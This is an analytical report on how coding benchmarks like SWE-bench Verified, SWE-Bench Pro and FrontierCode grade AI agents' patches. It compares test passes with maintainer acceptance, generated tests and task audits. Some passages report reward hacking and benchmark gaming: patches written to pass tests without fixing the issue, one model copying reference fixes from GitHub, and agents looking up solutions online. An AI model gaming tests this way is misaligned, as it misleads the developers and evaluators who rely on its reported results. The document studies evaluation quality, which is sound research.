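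The baseline is also imprecise. It rests on only 47 fixes, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81% from sampling error alone. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### The size of the gap

Test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than adjusted merge rates across the five models (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

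These two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57% of the issues and had a patch accepted on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. By this arithmetic, the rejected share is about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

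The gap remains despite uncertainty about the baseline. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true human acceptance rate were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied a good deal.

| Project | Adjusted gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 5.2 |
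| All three | 24.2 | 2.7 |

Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each. The pytest maintainer may be stricter than the others, or agents may write worse patches for pytest. The 47 human fixes are too few to tell which. The average may not apply to other projects.

### Broken code and merely bad code

When a maintainer rejects a passing patch because it fails at its core function or breaks other code, the tests were wrong to pass it. A rejection for code quality, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards, doesn't by itself show that the tests were wrong. METR puts rejections without a recorded reason in a separate category.

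The mix of these reasons varied by model and did not always follow the test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more passing patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among them. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on still more issues, yet its merge rate barely rose. According to METR, on many issues where the earlier model had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 had almost as many passing patches as Sonnet 4.5 (61 versus 63), but maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

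The 24-point gap includes patches that work but that no maintainer would want. Wang and colleagues' estimate that at least 11% of passing patches are wrong leaves those out, so the gap isn't an error rate and doesn't contradict that estimate. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also can't give a precise rate of wrong patches, because a maintainer who has already decided to reject a patch for its style has less reason to keep looking for bugs.

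METR recalculated its results, counting a passing patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About 11 points of the original gap thus came from patches that needed only minor changes, and the rest came from patches that needed substantial work. The 80% threshold was low, since about 85% of the human fixes met it.

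All of these patches were first attempts. On a real project, when a maintainer requests changes, the contributor usually revises the patch until the maintainer is satisfied. The agents never saw the maintainers' comments, so METR compared their first drafts with human fixes that had already been through this process. In the replies to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the study that its author also posted on LessWrong, one reader guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass. The reader had no data, but the guess is reasonable and, if correct, would make the agents look much less unusual.

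METR accepts this point. It doesn't claim that agents can't meet a maintainer's standard, and it expects better prompting or feedback to fix many of the quality problems. The objection is strongest for these rejections, because a maintainer can easily tell an agent to follow a convention. It is weaker for functional failures, because a developer who relies on the tests doesn't know that the patch needs revising and has to find the error before an agent can correct it.

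A maintainer's acceptance also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up open-source software. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 9 gave no significant improvement on their main workload or made it slower. Nearly half of the merged fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Performance is hard to judge by reading code, so maintainers probably miss more problems in these fixes than in ordinary bug fixes. The merges were in real projects, where some patches also turn out to need repairs later. METR's maintainers, who couldn't run the automatic checks, may have accepted patches with similar errors.

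### Whether merge rates are rising

Test scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly between the first and last of METR's five models. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly. This difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%.

The difference between how fast test scores and merge rates rose also depends on which data METR includes. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. Test scores rose faster than merge rates for Sphinx and pytest, but merge rates rose faster for scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak, and five models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

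Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, arguing from the same data that merge rates have not improved since early 2025. The post compares how well a gently rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant describe the merge rates. It tests each description by leaving out a data point, fitting the description to the others and predicting the missing value. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

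The differences are tiny. After taking square roots, the typical error was about 11 percentage points for the rising line and 10 for the constant. With 95 issues per model, sampling error on a single model's adjusted merge rate is around 6 percentage points. The constant also has an advantage with so few data points, because leaving one out can change a fitted line a lot. METR's data therefore don't establish whether merge rates improved, and they certainly don't support the post's conclusion that language models had got no better at programming for over a year.

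Readers on LessWrong also objected that the five models are not a consistent series. They come from two companies and include both mid-priced and flagship models, so some of the unevenness may reflect the choice of models rather than the pace of progress.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR used the time estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified as task lengths and fitted two curves of success against task length, one using the test results and one using the maintainers' decisions.

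| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon is six or seven times as long when judged by tests instead of maintainers. METR considers the large difference in level to be the only robust finding here. The chart gives the average difference as 27.5 hours, which must be a mistake for minutes, since the figures in the table differ by 27 minutes on average.

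The exact values deserve little trust. SWE-bench records task lengths only in broad bands, the shortest of which is "less than 15 minutes", so a horizon of 2 or 8 minutes is an extrapolation within or beyond that band. METR also describes no adjustment for the human baseline in this analysis, so part of the difference probably reflects how strict the maintainers were with everyone's patches. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

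### FrontierCode and newer models

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and no comparable blinded review of a later model's patches seems to have followed. These reviews are slow, and someone has to pay maintainers again for every new model. One alternative is for maintainers to write down their standards once, so that patches can be graded automatically against those standards.

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, took this approach in its benchmark FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each task, the maintainer also wrote criteria for judging patches and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets a score based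 on which criteria it meets and how they are weighted.

The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and build and style commands check that it fits the project.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't test for the problem.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch patches that wander beyond the task.
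- A language model adapts the maintainer's tests when a valid patch uses, say, a different function name.
- A language model also reads the patch and scores its quality against the maintainer's written instructions.

One example shows how far this standard is from correctness. The task, from a C++ project, was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and send every warning through it. Some warnings run over several lines:

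```cpp
// What the maintainer's criteria require
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// How Claude Opus 4.8 did it
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split the message in two. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero even though no test of the program's current behaviour could distinguish them. In METR's study, the maintainer would presumably have requested changes and cited code quality.

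At launch, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. These scores differ from merge rates because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that passed is at least as high as the score. Each score is an average over five runs at the reasoning setting that suited the model best. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so comparing these scores with METR's can't show whether newer models do better with maintainers.

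To make the criteria hard to cheat, Cognition had each author try to get a bad solution past them, then try to write a good but unusual solution that they would wrongly reject. Lu and colleagues say the false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but elsewhere on the same page the 81% refers to all misclassifications and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". The claim is hard for outsiders to check because Cognition did the analysis itself and is keeping the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

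The launch report also gives no human baseline like METR's. The maintainers chose criteria they believe would earn approval, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often a maintainer who read the agents' patches blind would reach the same verdict. This could matter, because METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. It is also unclear how much the score depends on the language models that do some of the grading.

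Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online, and that Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

Another company, Snorkel AI (2026), reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied on its Senior SWE-Bench, each with a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7%. Each model solved 33 tasks to that standard, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. These models are much newer than those METR studied, but a benchmark score like this doesn't show how a project's maintainers would have judged the same patches.

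## Stronger tests applied to patches that had already passed

Researchers have also added tests to existing benchmarks and regraded patches that agents had already submitted. PatchDiff tailors its tests to a single patch, whereas the tools UTBoost and SWE-ABS add tests to the task itself, so every agent's patch has to pass them. The accuracy of the new scores depends on the quality of the new tests, and language models write most of those tests.

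### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. The model reads the issue, the developers' tests and a list of the project's files, then picks three files where new tests might belong. It narrows these down to a function or class, then to particular lines, and writes tests there. It makes 61 attempts per task, nearly all at settings that make its output more varied.

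UTBoost runs each new test on the reference fix and on the agents' passing patches. These are all supposed to resolve the same issue, so they should get the same result. If they don't, two of the researchers read the test and the patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak. Once they accept a test, it can grade any later patch automatically.

One weak test came from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The developers' test blanks out whole rows, so `x` and `y` are always missing together. The patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent removes missing values from `x` and `y` separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. It passes the developers' test because blank rows shorten both lists equally. GPT-4o wrote a test in which only an `x` value is missing. The reference fix drops that row and continues, while the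 agent's patch stops with an error.

The new tests showed weak coverage in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). These percentages cover only the tasks where UTBoost found weak coverage, so they aren't error rates for the whole benchmark.

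Yu and colleagues report 345 wrong patches, but many of these were found without new tests. SWE-bench's grader searches the test log for the name and result of each test. When an entry ran over two lines, the grader could mistake part of a description for the test's name. Correcting this turned 64 passes on Lite and 79 on Verified into failures, some of which the new tests had also caught. The 79 make up nearly half of the 169 corrections on Verified.

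The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied for first place.

### SWE-ABS writes wrong patches to find weak tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML by a second group with the same first author, found many more weak tests. It used GPT-5 in two stages. The first three steps below target code that the existing tests never run, and the last three target wrong behaviour in code that those tests run without failing.

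1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests, and writes a wider set of tests, which it can run on the fixed code.
2. It checks its tests for anything tied too closely to the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens it.
3. SWE-ABS finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class, and measures which of them the tests never run. GPT-5 writes tests for those lines.
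4. GPT-5 writes up to two *mutants*, deliberately wrong versions of the fix that still pass the developers' tests.
5. Three language-model votes decide whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference fix.
6. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

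The mutants are useful because a test can run a line without checking that the line does the right thing. In an Astropy task, a file reader had to recognise "NO", which marks a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference fix converts the text to upper case before comparing it. A mutant accepted only "NO" and "no", and it passed because the existing tests used no other spelling. A test with "No" would expose the error.

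However, most of the improvement over UTBoost came before any of this refinement. GPT-5's first set of tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 tasks. Tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Using a newer model that could run its tests as it wrote them probably made the largest difference.

### The Django password example

Django has a command that opens the client program for PostgreSQL, a database. In django-10973, the task is to start this program with Python's `subprocess.run` and give it the password through an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be text, so the developers convert the password to a string first:

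```python
# Reference fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Patch by TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The developers' test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already a string. The added test also tries passwords of other types, such as a whole number:

| Password in the settings | Reference fix | TRAE's patch |
|---|---|---|
| `'secret'` | Works | Works |
| `12345` | Works | Python raises an error |

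Twenty-five passing patches left out the conversion, including this one from the leaderboard's top agent. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong.

Because of this difference, anyone who writes a numeric password without quotation marks will get an error. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, is only a request for the new way of starting the client and doesn't mention numeric passwords. Maintainers might disagree about whether the missing conversion is a bug, since some might say that a password should already be a string.

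### Regrading the leaderboard

Yu and colleagues regraded the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches. The last column below is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the agents stay in the same order and 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average fall in resolve rate (points) | Rank correlation |
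|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with faulty tests | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 | 0.82 |

Some agents lost much more than others:

| Agent | Score before | Score after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
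| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7th to 18th |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8th to 2nd |
| Bloop | 71.2% | 59.6% | 25th to 14th |

All 30 agents changed rank, but they had started within 8.4 points of one another, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. UTBoost's tests lowered scores by less than a point on average and still changed the rank of 24 of the 30.

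The ranking is much more stable when the scores are further apart. The paper also regrades 29 models that use only a command line, with original scores from 8% to 74%. None moved more than three places, although the best, Claude 4.5 Opus, fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Better tests therefore matter a great deal for the score itself and for choosing between agents with similar scores, but they hardly affect which models look strong and which look weak.

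Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, SWE-ABS rejected passing patches on 97 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, but their evidence for this is incomplete. They inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose new tests enforced details of the reference fix. After they corrected the tests, those tasks still accounted for 501 of the rejections, nearly a quarter. They also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes (46 and 29 in their conference slides). But they were sorting the patches by type of error, and they don't report how many of the 100 a reviewer would have accepted. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine whether the patch was correct in two thirds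 of the similar cases they examined.

### Requirements from code review

Tests can also check for what reviewers ask for. In one pull request to Pydantic, a data-validation library, the contributor added a feature by changing a public data format. A reviewer objected that the change would break other people's code and suggested a new parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another can check that code written for the old format still runs.

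*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 tasks built around requirements of this kind. For each task, a language model extracted the requirement from the review, found a place in a suitable project where it would make sense and planted a bug there. The tasks use new bugs because models might have seen the solutions to the original pull requests in training. The language model then wrote one test for the bug and another for the requirement, as well as a repair that passes only the first test and one that passes both. The two repairs show that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it's possible to do both. In one task, an export function should raise an error for unsupported data types, and the extra requirement is that the error message must name the type.

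Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of these (34%) failed the test for the requirement. The agents had received the requirement in writing, so these 221 repairs did not complete the assigned task.

| Model | Repairs that fixed the bug | Of these, failed the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (30%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (36%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (36%) |
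| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (54%) |

When He and colleagues withheld the requirement, about half of the repairs that fixed the bug failed to meet it. The agents are less to blame for this second figure, because they couldn't have known, for example, that an error message had to name the data type. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the requirement was stated and they had to meet it too. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the bugs fell from 71.6% to 61.7%, although each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

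He et al. filtered out review comments about naming, formatting and documentation, and any others they couldn't turn into a test. The same filter would probably have removed many of the complaints about code quality from METR's maintainers. So a maintainer may still send back a patch that passes both of SWE-Gate's tests.

### Security patches that stop the crash

Benchmarks for security repairs often require even less of a patch. A security report usually comes with a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw, and many benchmarks check little more than whether that input still crashes the program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug they also ran the tests the maintainers added with their own fix.

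| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' existing tests were little help, since 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated both arguments as strings when neither was. The maintainers corrected the check that caused this. A more defensive patch raises an error unless both arguments are strings. It stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP is supposed to accept and that the maintainers' test includes.

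Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That goes too far for the PHP example, where the defensive patch prevents the unsafe memory access. A user might well prefer a function that refuses some valid input to one that an attacker can crash. The argument is stronger for a patch that blocks only the input known to cause the crash and leaves the flaw in place, but failing the maintainers' test doesn't show which kind of patch it is.

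The one-third figure also isn't comparable to SWE-ABS's one fifth. SWE-bench already grades patches with the tests developers added alongside their fix, so it would have failed these security patches. SWE-ABS measures how many wrong patches pass such tests.

Giving the agent more information mostly helped it pass the weaker check. When Sonnet 4.0 could read a short Go program that triggered the bug, the share of Go patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

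Adding tests can also introduce grading errors. In a repair to Fiber, a web framework, the agent fixed the flaw correctly and expanded an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had edited the same test, so the grader couldn't insert their version and recorded the patch as a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about a third of the cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

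### How often generated tests are wrong

The maintainers' tests at least come from people who know the project, but tests written by a language model are often broken. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied tasks used to train coding agents, where a wrong patch that passes the tests earns a reward. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests without properly fixing the issue, then wrote new tests intended to reject them.

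Before using a new test, Rajan's program ran it on the reference fix, which should pass any valid test. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed and 6 gave no usable result. Excluding those 6, 61.9% failed. Rajan looked closely at six of the failed tests and found a definite mistake in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation.

A test that passes on the reference fix is still useless if it also passes on the wrong patch. A language model had judged whether each test would block the wrong patch it was meant for. Rajan then ran the tests on both the wrong patch and the reference fix, which settled 61 of the cases where the model's answer was yes. The model was right in 31 of them. In 14 others the test failed on the reference fix, and in the remaining 16 it passed on both patches.

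The 61.9% figure shows that nobody should grade patches with generated tests that haven't passed on the reference fix. It isn't an estimate of how many tests in UTBoost or SWE-ABS are faulty, because both tools run their tests on the reference fix and people reviewed the results. Rajan's sample was also small, with tests for 11 tasks from two projects, and Sonnet 4 is an old model by 2026 standards.

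An agent repairing code can't make that check because it doesn't have the reference fix. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents' own tests separate right patches from wrong ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, an average of 45 right and 89 wrong patches per task, and ran each agent's tests on all of them.

| Model | Tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
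|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but they also rejected about half of the right ones. Rejecting many wrong patches doesn't by itself show that tests are good, since a test that always fails rejects all of them. In the last column, a single mistake on any of about 130 patches counts as failure, so 9.2% doesn't mean that the tests are useless on the other tasks.

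Lu and colleagues call a patch right if it passes the benchmark's official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific, but some wrong patches probably remain among the "right" ones. When an agent's test catches one of these wrong patches, they count the catch as a mistake.

An example from Caddy, a web server, shows how hard some of these disagreements are to settle. The task was to add a setting that accepts several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test rejected one officially right patch because the patch didn't raise an error when the list of addresses was empty. The test accepted an officially wrong patch because it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do. The issue doesn't mention empty lists or the order of addresses.

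### Different from the reference fix, or wrong

Running generated tests on the reference fix removes broken tests, but it also assumes that the fix is correct. SWE-ABS instructs GPT-5 to adjust a test's inputs or expected outputs if the test fails on the fixed code. So if the developers' fix has a bug, like the SymPy fix that prints an empty tuple as `(,)`, the new tests can end up requiring that bug.

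The new tests can also miss faults. On 249 of the 500 Verified tasks, SWE-ABS rejected no patches. Some of those tasks probably have thorough tests, but in others GPT-5 may have missed the same cases as the developers. The new tests also can't catch faults that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, like the split warning in FrontierCode.

Rajan gives the best indication of how many differences from the reference fix actually matter. The audit covered 873 passing patches from SWE-smith, a public set of agent runs that researchers had used to train a coding model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short programs that ran each patch and its reference fix on the same inputs:

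| Finding | Patches (of 873) |
|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 530 (60.7%) |
| Behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) |
| Judged wrong by Claude Opus 5.5 on review | 60 (6.9%) |

The model judged 91 of the 169 patches in the second row harmless and 18 unclear. Its reason for a harmless verdict was often that the patch differed only in ordering, formatting or random values. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. The share of wrong patches would be somewhat higher under a second model's review, but no person checked any of these verdicts.

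The gap is even wider on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a stated requirement. Two models independently judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the patches examined. TestJack, another tool that writes tests for passing patches, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Even so, most of the difference between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from how much evidence each method requires before it calls a patch wrong.

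## Audits of benchmark tasks by engineers and AI reviewers

Adding tests to a benchmark can only lower its scores, because a patch that failed the original tests will still fail. But some of the original tests were too strict. To find them, engineers and AI reviewers have audited the tasks, comparing each task's description with what its tests require.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

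In 49 of the 82, the tests enforced details of the developers' own implementation. In pylint-4551, for example, a user asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose for their fix, which the issue never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error, however well it reads type hints.

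In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour missing from the task description. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and a model can fail because a test rejects correct patches, so such tests were probably more common in the audited tasks than in the rest. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of those.

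*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) shows how strongly this kind of selection affects the result. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable fix written from the issue alone would pass the tests, and flagged a task if both models answered no. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries had resolved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had resolved. Across all of Verified, they flagged 23%, a much better guess at the overall share than 59.4%.

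OpenAI's February audit selected tasks that a model kept failing, so it was also less likely to include tasks with weak tests, which are easy to pass. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how often wrong patches pass.

Some passes on strict tests may depend on the model remembering the fix, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Its patch may well be correct, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could have worked out the fix from the issue.

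### The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people wrote a list of requirements for each task and checked that the tests were relevant. The best model solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks at launch. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the process:

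1. An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each of the 286 several times. They could search the repository, run tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731).
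3. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each of the same 286 tasks. They formed a judgement from the prompt, the tests and the reference fix before they looked at the filter's analysis. This route identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were flawed and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts exclude any flaws the filter missed.

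OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds, three of which tend to make scores too low:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
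| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the feature, so an incomplete patch passes | Too high |

One misleading prompt comes from OpenLibrary, the project that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies as the source of the task. The agent has to write a function that turns an entry in a book's table of contents into a line of text. The prompt specifies the exact spacing and gives examples, but the hidden tests expect something else. With `␣` standing for a space:

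```text
Example in the prompt      Required by the tests
␣| Chapter 1 | 1           ␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
**␣| Chapter 1 | 1         **␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
```

A patch that follows the prompt by putting one space before the first bar fails the test, while a patch that puts two spaces there, contrary to the prompt, can pass. The test can therefore cause both a false rejection and a false acceptance.

### Too strict and too weak

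The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Other tests pass only if the code reproduces a bug. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the "is not one of" operator originally behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the original tests, which require the program to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

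Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, then had a language model judge which patches were correct. By that model's judgments, the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

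If those rates held for every agent, the net effect would depend on what share of the tasks the agent really solved. An agent that solved 20% would score 22%, because the two errors nearly cancel. One that solved 80% would score about 62%, because it would have many more correct patches for strict tests to reject. As agents improve, strict tests distort their scores more and weak tests distort them less.

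But the rates can't be right for every agent, because an agent whose patches were all correct would score only 76%, and OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the judge may have made mistakes. Some agents also had access to the reference fixes, which pass even the most unreasonable tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

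Aggarwal and Hu tested their flags on Verified by having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for flagged tasks. In django-16667, for instance, a date selector should stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the original test also requires it to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests aimed at the issue, 61% passed the loosened tests.

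Some of the patches that pass after the flagged tests are loosened are probably wrong. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, mostly on a few tasks where the looser tests let incomplete fixes through. If all the newly passing patches on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. SWE-ABS's stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. The two corrections partly offset each other, so applying only one can make a score less accurate.

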